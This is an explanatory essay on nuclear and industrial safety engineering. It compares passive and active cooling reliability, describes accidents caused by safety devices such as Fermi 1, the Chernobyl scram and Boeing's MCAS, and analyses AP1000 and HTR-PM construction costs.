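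The same change appears in *Departures and Exemptions Requests*, part of the application for the William States Lee plant in South Carolina, so it was not a response to conditions at one site. In *Passive Core Cooling System (PXS) Condensate Return* (2017), the NRC approved a licence amendment and an exemption on condensate return for two more units, at the Virgil C. Summer plant in the same state.

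The tank could have received too little water even with no stuck valve or broken pipe, so a reliability study that counted only broken components would have missed the problem. This correction does not prove that the commenter was right in 2006, because a pumped system can also contain a design error.

### Are passive systems more reliable than pumps?

Two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared active and passive cooling directly, and neither showed a clear advantage for the passive system. Eul's 2006 master's thesis, *The impact of passive safety systems*, compared two versions of a simplified isolation condenser, one relying on natural circulation and the other using a pump. The passive version's performance was less certain, provided that the pump in the other version was tested at least once every five months.

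The test interval matters because a standby pump can break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once in 20 years on average. If the staff test the pump every five months, a fault goes unnoticed for two and a half months on average, so the chance of finding the pump broken in an emergency is about

(1/20) × (5/12) × (1/2) ≈ 1%

With a test every two years, it would be 5%. A short test can show that a pump runs, but it is harder to show how well water will circulate in a hot reactor during an accident. The five-month threshold applies to Eul's simplified system and is not a general rule. His result also concerns uncertainty about performance, which is not quite the same as the probability of failure. The nuclear specialists he surveyed still preferred passive designs, which they expected to be safer and cheaper.

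Oh and Golay (2008), in *Methods for Comparative Assessment of Active and Passive Safety Systems*, studied systems that remove decay heat from a pressurised-water reactor. They found that the active system could be more reliable than the passive one in this application. The passive system's designers had optimised its cost, which left it with a much smaller capacity and made functional failure a greater concern. The result therefore reflects the system's size as much as its passivity. A larger passive cooler would have been less likely to fail functionally, as in the third row of the table above, but would have cost more.

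Estimates for whole plants look more favourable to passive designs. Burgazzi cites a 2008 comparison by Dube in which new reactors with passive safety systems had somewhat lower core damage frequencies than new reactors with active ones. Both groups generally had lower risks than reactors already in operation.

Not every design follows this pattern. *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), a list of estimates in the NRC's files, gives 1 accident in 100 million reactor-years for the ESBWR, a passive boiling-water reactor, and 1 in 5 million for the ABWR, a boiling-water reactor with mainly active systems. But the estimate for the passive AP1000, about 1 in 2 million, is worse than the ABWR's. Operating experience is far too short to confirm any of these figures.

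The MIT results and the plant estimates can both be right, because Oh and Golay compared single cooling systems, while a core damage frequency covers a whole plant. The AP1000, for instance, has ordinary pumps as well as passive systems. A passive plant also avoids accidents in which the power fails and the diesels do not start. If these accidents account for much of the risk, the plant can be safer overall even though its passive cooler is no more reliable than a well-tested pump. However, the plant estimates may be too optimistic if they leave out functional failure.

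Burgazzi goes further and concludes that active systems are more reliable than passive ones once the comparison includes functional failure. His evidence does not establish this as a general rule. Of the 12 factors he compares, six favour each type. Several of the six that count against passive systems, including the reliability method and licensing, concern the difficulty of proving that a system is reliable, and a system can work well even if it is hard to assess. His table better supports his other claim, that passive systems are neither better nor worse in general.

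### Accidents outside the claim

A reactor that survives every loss of cooling can still be damaged in other ways. For example, the HTR-PM is protected against melting, but air or water could enter the core and damage it.

Hot graphite oxidises in air and releases heat. A single opening lets air in slowly, but two openings at different heights can make the reactor act like a chimney, with hot gas leaving at the top and fresh air entering at the bottom. The buoyancy that helps cool a passive reactor would then supply the oxygen. If, for example, 0.1 kilograms of air a second entered the core and all its oxygen formed carbon dioxide, the reaction would consume about 31 kilograms of graphite an hour and release nearly 0.3 MW. One day after shutdown, a 250 MW module produces about 1.1 MW of decay heat, so the oxidation would add roughly a quarter to the heat that has to escape. It could also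 damage the graphite around the fuel particles, which the design relies on to confine radioactive material.

Water can raise reactivity in a pebble bed because its hydrogen slows neutrons. The fuel counteracts this, but only by getting hotter. Steam also reacts with hot graphite to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide. This reaction absorbs heat, but both gases can burn if they later mix with air. In 1978, about 27 tonnes of water leaked from the steam generator into AVR, an experimental pebble-bed reactor at Jülich in West Germany. Its steam generator sat above the core, unlike the HTR-PM's.

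External damage can disable a passive system by breaking the structures it needs. For example, a crack can drain the pool or roof tank that holds the water meant to absorb the heat. Burgazzi still considers external events a reason to favour passive systems, because a heat sink inside a strong building can keep working when the grid and outside water supplies have failed and the staff cannot act.

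Fukushima partly supports both points. A parliamentary commission suspected that the earthquake had cracked a pipe in Unit 1, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority found no plant data indicating a leak before the tsunami. Even a leak at the largest permitted rate would have drained at most 2.3 of the reactor's 205 cubic metres of coolant in ten hours. The condenser's pipes and tank apparently survived the earthquake, and the flood disabled the electrical equipment that controlled the valves.

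Sabotage is harder to analyse than an earthquake because an attacker can choose the weakest point and deliberately disable several layers. Multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities is then meaningless. The IAEA defines a "foolproof" system as safe only against well-intentioned human mistakes. A saboteur could close a valve, drain a tank or block an air duct. Heat conduction and thermal expansion don't depend on valves, but the heat must still reach a heat sink.

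Preparing for an attack can also help in an accident. In 2006 and 2008, American regulators told their Japanese counterparts about measures to take if terrorists damaged a plant and cut off its power. According to the Science Council, the Japanese regulator did not pass the information on to the plants' owners. The Council thinks such preparations might have let Unit 1's operators reopen the condenser valves by hand and prevent the meltdown. This is doubtful for condenser A because, according to the National Research Council, nobody could reach the inner valves. It is more plausible for condenser B if its inner valves had stayed open, since the operators would then have needed to open only the two valves outside the containment.

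## When does an added safety measure cause accidents?

The circuit that may have closed the isolation condenser's valves at Fukushima was a safety measure, installed in case a steam pipe broke. An added device makes a plant safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The danger is greatest when a false activation does serious damage, when the device can fail without anyone noticing, or when people drop other precautions because they trust it.

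### How a protective device does harm

A new part can come loose and damage something else, as a metal plate did in the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966. A safety device can also go off when there is no danger. In July 1998, a carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing system at a US government laboratory in Idaho discharged during electrical maintenance, when there was no fire, and the gas killed a worker.

Other faults stay hidden until someone needs the device. The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had an independent switch to stop the filling. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold the lever in the working position. The site's staff did not know this and had not fitted one, so the switch did nothing when the petrol reached it.

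A safety device can confuse people even when it works. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the crew of a Russian airliner received an order to descend from a controller and an order to climb from an automatic collision-avoidance system. They descended and hit a cargo plane whose crew were following their own system's order to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

People may also rely on a device too much. Suppose an operator who watches a tank's gauge misses 1 dangerous rise in 100, and the company adds an alarm that fails 1 time in 10. If the operator keeps watching as carefully as before, both fail 1 time in 1,000. If the operator stops watching and waits for the alarm, the tank overflows in 1 dangerous rise out of 10, ten times as often as before the company added the alarm.

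### Missed dangers and false trips

Designers can reduce some of these errors by combining several sensors, as in the two-out-of-four rule for reactor scrams. In that example, each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.01 probability of causing a false trip in a given month.

In one-out-of-two logic, either channel can trip the plant. A danger goes unnoticed only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. But a false signal from either channel is enough for a false trip, so its probability is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. Two-out-of-two logic requires both channels to agree, which swaps the two figures. In two-out-of-three logic, either kind of error requires at least two channels to be wrong together:

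3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

| Logic | Missed danger | False trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two out of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

With a fixed number of channels, a voting rule that misses fewer dangers causes more false trips. A looser rule trips the plant on every set of readings that would trip it under a stricter rule, and also on others, some of them false. Two-out-of-three logic improves on a single channel in both respects, but the company has to buy, test and repair two more channels. Adding a fourth channel while still requiring only two votes for a trip makes missed dangers 75 times rarer but doubles the false trips.

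False trips interrupt production, and they can also cause accidents. Suppose the real danger arises once in ten years and always causes an accident if no channel detects it. In that time, a single channel would produce 1.2 false trips, and one-out-of-two logic about 2.4. The second channel prevents 0.0099 accidents, so it does more harm than good if more than 1 false trip in 120 leads to an equally bad accident. Needless reactor scrams are rarely dangerous enough to reach that threshold, but needless dives in an aircraft may be.

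All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's misses had a cause shared by all the channels, as in the earlier beta-factor calculation, two-out-of-three logic would miss at least 1 danger in 1,000, more than three times the figure in the table.

### Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Michigan, licensed for 200 MW of heat. In 1956, the US government's expert advisers on reactor safety worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect below it in a mass compact enough to restart the chain reaction. *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience* (Flanagan, 2019) recounts that they asked for measures to keep the melted fuel spread out. In 1959, the builders fitted six zirconium plates beneath the core.

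The plates covered a steel cone that directed incoming sodium up into the core and would have spread out falling fuel. Zirconium melts at a higher temperature than steel, so the plates would have protected the cone. They were about a millimetre thick, had no moving parts and needed no power or signal.

In the summer of 1966, the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was up to 47% hotter than the rest, according to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013). The staff moved the assemblies, but the hot spots did not follow them and changed place at each start-up. In hindsight, this suggests that the sodium was carrying a loose object from one inlet to another.

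On 5 October, radiation alarms sounded at 34 MW while the operators were raising the power. Fuel had melted in two neighbouring assemblies. Lochbaum gives the power as 50%, the highest the reactor had reached. But *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968) records operation at 100 MW from July, so the reactor had run at much higher power without melting its fuel.

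The search for the cause took more than two years. In January 1968, engineers identified an object below the core as one of the six plates, and flow tests reasonably confirmed that it could have blocked the two assemblies. That November, after draining the sodium, they found a second loose plate against the underside of the core support, where it fully covered four inlet holes and partly covered eight more. Nobody knew when this plate had come loose, but Costello (1969), in a later report of the same title, judged it the more likely cause because it had a broader flat surface.

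The plates were probably attached with screws. Flanagan describes them as welded on, but Costello's reports are more convincing because they describe in detail how engineers melted the heads of the screws to remove the remaining four plates. The plant's owner did not replace the plates. Lochbaum explains that the accident they were meant for, a complete loss of sodium flow, later turned out to be impossible.

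The plates were a partial measure against an unlikely but very serious accident, and they caused a smaller one. Better fastening might have prevented the smaller accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that reviewers could also have prevented it by asking at the design stage what would happen if a plate broke loose. Designers of later sodium reactors gave each fuel assembly several inlets so that one object could not block them all.

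### The Chernobyl shutdown button

At Chernobyl, the scram, a safety measure meant to shut down the reactor in an emergency, did harm. The RBMK reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry off heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so reactivity could rise when water boiled or left the core.

Most control rods had a neutron absorber with a length of graphite hanging below it. When operators withdrew the absorber, the graphite took its place in the core and kept water out. This made the rod more effective, because reinserting it replaced graphite, which absorbs few neutrons, with a strong absorber.

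But the graphite was shorter than the core. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a fully withdrawn rod left 1.25 metres of water in the channel below the graphite. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out, which raised reactivity in the lower part of the core. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

This "positive scram" effect was dangerous only under unusual conditions, nearly all of which were present on the night of 26 April 1986. The operators had withdrawn most of the control rods. Xenon in the middle of the core absorbed so many neutrons that the upper and lower halves reacted almost independently. Absorbers entering at the top therefore did little to slow the reaction in the lower half.

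An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for a rapid rise in power sounded three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. If the rods moved at a constant speed through the 7-metre core, they had travelled about 1.2 metres by then, almost enough to push out all the water below the graphite.

The IAEA's advisory group concluded that the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". It did not identify a definite trigger, because a pump disturbance or a broken fuel channel could have caused much the same accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that power had not risen while the pumps were slowing down. If so, the scram is more likely to have been the trigger. Dyatlov was not a neutral witness, since a Soviet court had convicted him over the accident.

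In 1986, the same group of IAEA advisers had put more of the blame on the operators and stated that an automatic trip the operators had blocked "would have saved the reactor". The group dropped that claim in 1992 because of the positive scram effect, since the trip would have inserted the same rods. By then, it had shifted its emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems.

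Soviet engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and announced changes, but made none, and many people assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought the rule was for keeping the power evenly distributed, and did not know that it affected the shutdown. The computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

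### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS extended an existing trim system and pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

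On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS forced the nose down. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators listed, including the reliance on a single sensor.

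Lion Air's maintenance crews had not noticed that the sensor was miscalibrated, although the aircraft had also been hard to control on its previous flight. The flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that several alerts at once overwhelmed the pilots. According to Business Jet Traveler, investigators for the US House of Representatives also found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

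A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. House investigators blamed a series of errors by Boeing and its regulator rather than any single cause (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The Indonesian investigators had reached the same conclusion about the sensor.

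MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, the single-channel logic in the first row of the voting table, although the aircraft carried two. At the table's error rates, requiring both sensors to agree would have cut false activations from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and doubled missed activations to 2 in 100. That is a good trade for this system because a missed activation would have left the pilots with an aircraft that handled somewhat differently with its nose high, whereas a false activation could put it into a dive. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree.

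### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better engineering could prevent every such accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step quickly follows another, with little time or slack to intervene. Complexity lets small failures combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before anyone understands it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident, however rare.

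Three Mile Island was his main example. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water.

Safety devices can make a system more complex. Twenty components can interact in 190 different pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. Perrow also thought that staff need freedom to improvise when components interact unexpectedly, but that tightly coupled systems need strict central control. He believed that no organisation could provide both.

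Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no scale for complexity or coupling, and a long run without accidents does not rule out one that is rare but inevitable. The theory also fits the three cases above only partly. A loose plate blocked the sodium at Fermi 1, one bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS, and Soviet engineers had known about the positive scram for three years before the accident. Ordinary design review could have caught each fault, so the accidents are hard to call unavoidable.

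The political scientist Scott Sagan found support for Perrow in the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bomber was there to watch an early-warning radar station in case the station lost contact. If it had crashed onto the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

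In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan set out three ways in which extra safeguards can backfire:

- *Common-mode failure.* An added element can disable the others. If 1 guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such person, who may be able to defeat the rest.
- *Social shirking.* People take less care when they believe that someone else will catch a mistake.
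- *Overcompensation.* Managers use the added protection as a reason to take more risk. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather in 1986, partly because each booster joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The cold stiffened both.

### The high-reliability reply

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that had few accidents despite dangerous work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one that looks unsafe. Officers follow the chain of command in routine work, but in a tense moment whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions.

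This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew switches between central control and local judgement. It also shows that overlapping checks need not encourage shirking if people train together constantly and expect to speak up. But the researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had adopted the same habits and still had accidents. Sagan found serious near misses in the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber and missile force, which was also known for its discipline.

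Where accidents are common enough, counting them with and without a measure gives better evidence than either theory. Like MCAS, electronic stability control acts automatically on sensor readings, braking individual wheels when a car starts to skid. *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (Farmer, 2010) estimated that the system reduced a car's risk of a fatal crash by about a third. This is a net figure, so it already includes any fatal crashes caused by the system itself or by drivers relying on it.

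Nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, which is consistent with a net benefit from added measures. But operators also changed their training, procedures and equipment in those years, so nobody can say how much any one device contributed.

### Removing the hazard instead

Trevor Kletz, the chemical safety writer behind the idea of inherent safety, wanted engineers to reduce the hazard before they added devices to control it. He had in mind a recent explosion of cyclohexane vapour at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people in 1974. The plant held a large stock of hot cyclohexane because only a small part reacted on each pass and the rest had to go through again.

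In *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), Kletz argued for designing plants to contain smaller amounts of dangerous material. Engineers can use less of it, choose a safer substance, or keep a dangerous one at a lower temperature and pressure. They can also simplify the plant so that it has fewer parts that can fail and fewer opportunities for mistakes.

Nitroglycerine was one of his favourite examples. Manufacturers used to make it in batches of about a tonne, and the operator who watched the temperature sat on a one-legged stool so that he would fall off if he fell asleep. Later plants made it continuously in a small reactor that held roughly a kilogram. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the quantity of explosive, so a thousandth of the quantity does the same damage only a tenth as far away and endangers a hundredth of the area.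 The stool was a partial measure against an inattentive operator, whereas the small reactor made a one-tonne explosion in that vessel impossible whatever the operator did.

A smaller stock can move the risk elsewhere, especially to transport. Suppose a factory uses 800 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year, which arrives in ten 80-tonne rail wagons. Its managers replace the 80-tonne storage tank with one of 20 tonnes and switch to 40 lorry loads. Assume that either tank has a 1-in-100,000 chance of bursting in a year, that a wagon has a 1-in-a-million chance of losing its load on each trip, and that a lorry is five times as likely to do so. The average losses are then:

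| | Storage (tonnes a year) | Transport (tonnes a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tank, rail | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| Small tank, road | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.0042 |

The new arrangement rules out an 80-tonne release, but the average loss is 2.6 times higher, and more of it falls on people who live along the road. The factory may still be right to change if one very large release would be far worse than several small ones. If the lorries had been as safe per trip as the wagons, the average loss would have fallen.

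A safer substance can also create a different hazard. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia, and later turned out to damage the ozone layer.

Engineers can avoid storing and transporting a dangerous chemical by making it where they need it and using it at once. After Bhopal, DuPont did this with methyl isocyanate at its plant in La Porte, Texas. The plant then held kilograms of it instead of tonnes. In 2014, another toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, leaked in the plant's insecticide unit and killed four workers.

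## What does passive safety cost in a nuclear plant?

A passive plant needs fewer pumps, diesel generators and valves than a conventional one, which should make it cheaper to build and maintain. But it also needs large raised tanks and, in some designs, a much bigger core, vessel and building for each unit of output. The first AP1000s took roughly twice as long to build as planned, and the two built in the United States cost more than twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came from unfinished designs, inexperienced builders and poor management, and the passive equipment probably accounted for a small part.

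### What the designers expected to save

In a conventional plant, an emergency pump needs a diesel generator, cooling water, cables and an earthquake-resistant room, all built and inspected to nuclear safety standards. If gravity can replace the pump in an emergency, the plant can do without the pump or buy an ordinary one for everyday use.

In 1992 the National Research Council reported industry estimates of how much less equipment and building volume passive plants would need, without checking them independently. Compared with a conventional 600 MW pressurised-water plant, a passive one would have 60% fewer valves, 35% fewer large pumps and half the volume of earthquake-resistant buildings. The nuclear part of the plant would need 75% less piping and 80% less control cable. A passive boiling-water plant would have 73% fewer large pumps but only 16% fewer valves. These estimates don't show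 how much money the changes would save, or how much of that saving the new tanks and heat exchangers would offset.

American utilities also wanted passive plants to be quick to build. They allowed 42 months from first concrete to commercial operation and required 90% of the design to be complete before construction began. A 2006 estimate for the AP1000 was also 42 months, although that reactor produces nearly twice as much electricity as the plants the utilities had in mind.

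Georgia Power, the main owner of the Vogtle plant, made a similar promise to its state regulator in 2008. According to IEEFA, an American institute that studies energy finance, the company argued that two AP1000s would cost less and take far less time to build than earlier nuclear plants. It based this argument mainly on modular construction, in which factories make large sections of the plant and cranes lift them into place. A conventional reactor could also be built this way, so the promised savings did not depend on passive safety alone.

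### The price of a low power density

Passive cooling lowers power density most in designs that rely on heat escaping through a solid core. The HTR-PM's core produces about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre as that of a pressurised-water reactor. Its hot helium raises the plant's efficiency to about 40%, compared with 33% for the pressurised-water reactor, so it needs about 25 times the core volume for the same electrical output.

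Such a core also has to stay narrow, so a large plant needs several reactors. Dong puts the usual limit for an inherently safe pebble-bed module at around 200 MW of heat and recommends connecting several modules to one turbine. Even with 250 MW modules, it would take about 14 to match a large water-cooled reactor. If all the cores had the same shape, the 14 together would have roughly 24 times the surface area of the single water-cooled core. Each module would also need its own vessel, blower and steam generator.

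Engineers often estimate the effect of size with the six-tenths rule, which makes the cost of equipment proportional to its capacity raised to the power 0.6. Replacing one unit with n smaller ones of the same total capacity then multiplies the cost by

n × (1/n)^0.6 = n^0.4

By this estimate, 14 modules would cost about 2.9 times as much as one large unit. Building the same module repeatedly should reduce the extra cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that published projections for nuclear plants assume costs fall by 1% to 10% each time the total built doubles. At 10%, the average module would cost 77% as much as the first, and the 14 together would still cost about 2.2 times as much as one large unit. The scaling rule behind these estimates is rough and applies only to the parts that the designers duplicate. It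 also omits any savings from equipment that a self-cooling reactor no longer needs.

The HTR-PM took about eleven years to build. According to Power Magazine, the plant's researchers wrote in a 2024 journal article that its electricity still cost about 20% more than electricity from commercial pressurised-water plants. They expected mass production of modules to close the gap. That would be a remarkably small difference for a first plant with such a low power density, but the figure is the developers' own. It also measures the cost of generating electricity, so it does not show how much the low power density added to the cost of construction.

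The penalty is much smaller for water-cooled passive reactors, whose designers lowered the power density only modestly. The industry official quoted by the National Research Council considered the lower density an advantage, because he thought earlier designers had increased the size and power density of reactors too much and too quickly.

### What the AP1000s cost

Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, collected the costs and schedules of the first eight AP1000s. Utilities built them in pairs, starting in China in 2009 and in the United States in 2013:

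| Plant | Planned construction time | Actual time | First estimate for the pair | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | About 4 years | 10.3 and 10.4 years | $14 billion | $31–35 billion |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | 4–5 years | Abandoned in 2017 | $9.8 billion | Over $9 billion spent |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | About 4.5 years | 9.4 and 8.9 years | 32.4 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) |
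| Haiyang 1 and 2, China | About 5 years | 9.1 and 8.6 years | Not published | Not published |

The total cost of Vogtle depends on what is included. S&P Global (2024) explains that several owners financed their shares separately and received $3.7 billion after Westinghouse, the original builder, went bankrupt. Witnesses before the state regulator put the total at $32 billion to $35 billion or higher.

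Interest makes up much of the difference between estimates. Economists usually compare plants by their overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Vogtle's was about $11,000 per kilowatt, or roughly $24 billion for 2,200 MW. Spangler and colleagues describe the owners' $31 billion as excluding financing, but this is hard to reconcile with their overnight figure. The remaining $11 billion or so of the highest estimate is probably mostly interest, which builds up quickly when a project runs six or seven years late.

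The 2,314 MW Sanmen plant cost about $3,150 per kilowatt, less than a third of Vogtle's overnight cost. The ratio is approximate because exchange rates, wages and accounting differ between the two countries. The two plants have nearly the same passive cooling systems, so those systems cannot account for most of the difference in cost.

### How much did the passive equipment add?

The best evidence that passive safety adds cost comes from the containment. In an older Westinghouse plant, a thin steel liner and a concrete building together resisted pressure from inside and impacts from outside. The AP1000 separates them so that air can rise through the gap and cool the steel, which means each structure must support itself.

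Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated that this made the steel shell five times thicker. The extra thickness caused about 70% of the increase in the containment's direct cost between 1987 and 2017. A free-standing shell let builders use cheaper steel and install it faster, but these savings were smaller than the added expense.

The containment's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the whole plant's in 1976 and 1987. It then roughly doubled by 2017, with about 80% of the rise coming after 1987. Taking 3.5% as the starting share, the thicker steel added about

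3.5% × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 2%

of the cost of a 1976 plant. The true figure is higher, because thicker steel also requires more supervision and engineering. But even if every dollar of steelwork brought two dollars of such indirect costs, the total would be about 6%. Vogtle's cost rose by about 128% after inflation. The shell is only one of the AP1000's passive features, and the savings on diesels and safety pumps count against it, so the net cost of passive safety could be higher or lower than this.

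Labour explains much more. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, workers installed only a quarter to a third as much steel per hour as the industry's cost guidelines assume, and a thirteenth to an eighth as much concrete. Factory-made modules did not raise productivity on site, perhaps because workers lacked the skills to join them and inspecting them took extra steps.

Managers at both American plants began construction before the design was complete. The licence fixed the design, so changes could require the regulator's approval, and Vogtle's owners submitted more than 180 requests for licence amendments. The engineering company Bechtel audited V.C. Summer and found that "the issued design is often not constructible". The United States had also gone decades without starting construction of a reactor, and many experienced workers and suppliers had left the industry.

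Some of these problems involved passive safety. Spangler and colleagues list the steel containment among the novel features that required rework, and the AP1000's condensate return also had to be corrected after the design was licensed. In most cases, though, the problems arose because the design was new, which would also have been true of a new active design. The European reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, which rely mainly on active safety systems, also ran far over budget and behind schedule.

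Shirvan (2024), in *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, tried to separate Vogtle's one-off problems from the cost of the design. He estimated that the overnight cost of a second American project could be about 40% lower than Vogtle's. Inexperienced staff, a new licensing process and the incomplete design accounted for 65% of the possible reduction. Much of the rest would come from fewer supply delays, lessons from finishing the first two reactors, and avoiding another bankruptcy.

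None of this shows that a passive plant is cheaper than an active one built by an equally experienced team. Evidence from China hints that it may cost more. Chinese engineers redesigned the passive AP1000 around Chinese suppliers, partly to bring its cost down towards that of the CPR-1000, an older Chinese reactor with mainly active safety systems. But China had already built many CPR-1000s, so the difference in cost may reflect experience as well as passive safety.

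### Will later plants be cheaper?

The best evidence that later plants will at least be faster to build comes from China. Its second series took an average of 547 days from the first concrete to the installation of the reactor vessel, compared with 1,249 days for the first series. Most of the second series is unfinished, however, and could still be delayed, since the first series fell behind mainly in the later stages. The first CAP1400, a larger Chinese version of the AP1000, reached the grid after 5.3 years, close to the planned 4.7.

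The next pair of reactors at Lianjiang is expected to cost $5.6 billion, or about $2,400 per kilowatt. This is a quarter less than Sanmen's final cost, but Sanmen ended up costing 54% more than its first estimate.

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American nuclear plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also looked separately at the four most-built standard designs, to check whether mixing designs had hidden savings from building the same one repeatedly. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

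Forecasters assume that the next American AP1000s will break this pattern. Shirvan expects an overnight cost of $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt for another pair at Vogtle; the upper figure includes a 25% reserve for unexpected costs. Spangler and colleagues project $10,000 per kilowatt for the second American plant, $7,800 for the third and $6,200 for the fourth, but caution investors not to rely on these numbers. The US Department of Energy found that Vogtle Unit 4 cost about 20% less than Unit 3, which gives the projections some support.

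*AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT*, from World Nuclear News, reported a forecast of $4,300 per kilowatt for the next American plant. Shirvan's later figure is nearly twice as high, partly because of inflation and because he added the owner's costs. Tim Echols, a member of Georgia's utility commission, told S&P Global that he would vote for another reactor only if the federal government covered the risk of overruns.

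### The cost of correcting a mistake

A cost comparison of passive and active systems includes both construction and any changes the plant may need during its 60 or 80 years of operation. Oh and Golay found that an active cooling system could be cheaper over its lifetime than a passive one, since its capacity is easier to increase. A larger pump may be enough in an active system, while a natural-circulation loop might need a bigger tank or heat exchanger, or more height between the two, inside a finished building.

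Suppose a passive system costs $50 million and an active one $60 million. Increasing the capacity later would cost $80 million for the passive system and $5 million for the active one. If there is a 1-in-4 chance that the plant will need the increase, the expected costs are:

- passive: 50 + 0.25 × 80 = $70 million
- active: 60 + 0.25 × 5 = $61.25 million

The active system is cheaper if the passive system has more than about a 13% chance of needing an upgrade. A designer can reduce that chance by making the passive system larger from the start, but this loses some of its price advantage. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, a utility whose plants rely mainly on active systems, paid for Oh and Golay's study, though the reasoning doesn't depend on who funded it.

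According to Eul, a passive plant has fewer components to inspect and maintain while it operates, but its licensing may take longer, and unpredictably so, because regulators have less data on how reliably it works. For example, Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP1000 in March 2002 and received it in 2006, but regulators did not approve the revised version that Vogtle used until 2011. Passive safety was not the only reason for the wait, since new requirements such as protection against aircraft impact contributed to the revisions.

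### Can passive safety replace the containment building?

Designers of passive reactors could recover some of their costs by leaving out other layers of protection. The most disputed of these is the pressure-tight containment building. A *functional containment* uses several barriers together to keep radioactive material in, and none of them has to be a pressure-tight building. In the HTR-PM, the coatings on the fuel particles retain most of the radioactive material.

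The designers argue that a sealed building could be a disadvantage. If a helium pipe breaks, the gas that escapes first carries little radioactivity, because the fuel has not yet heated up. A sealed building would trap this gas, and its pressure could later push fission products out through any leak. The HTR-PM building releases the early gas through filters. GRS explains that by the time the fuel is hottest, the pressure inside is low and the remaining gas is easy to filter.

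The argument depends on the fuel. An HTR-PM core contains about five billion coated particles, so the failure of a few thousand hardly matters. But a manufacturing fault or an unexpectedly high temperature could damage many particles at once. This would be a common-cause failure, like identical valves failing from the same defect.

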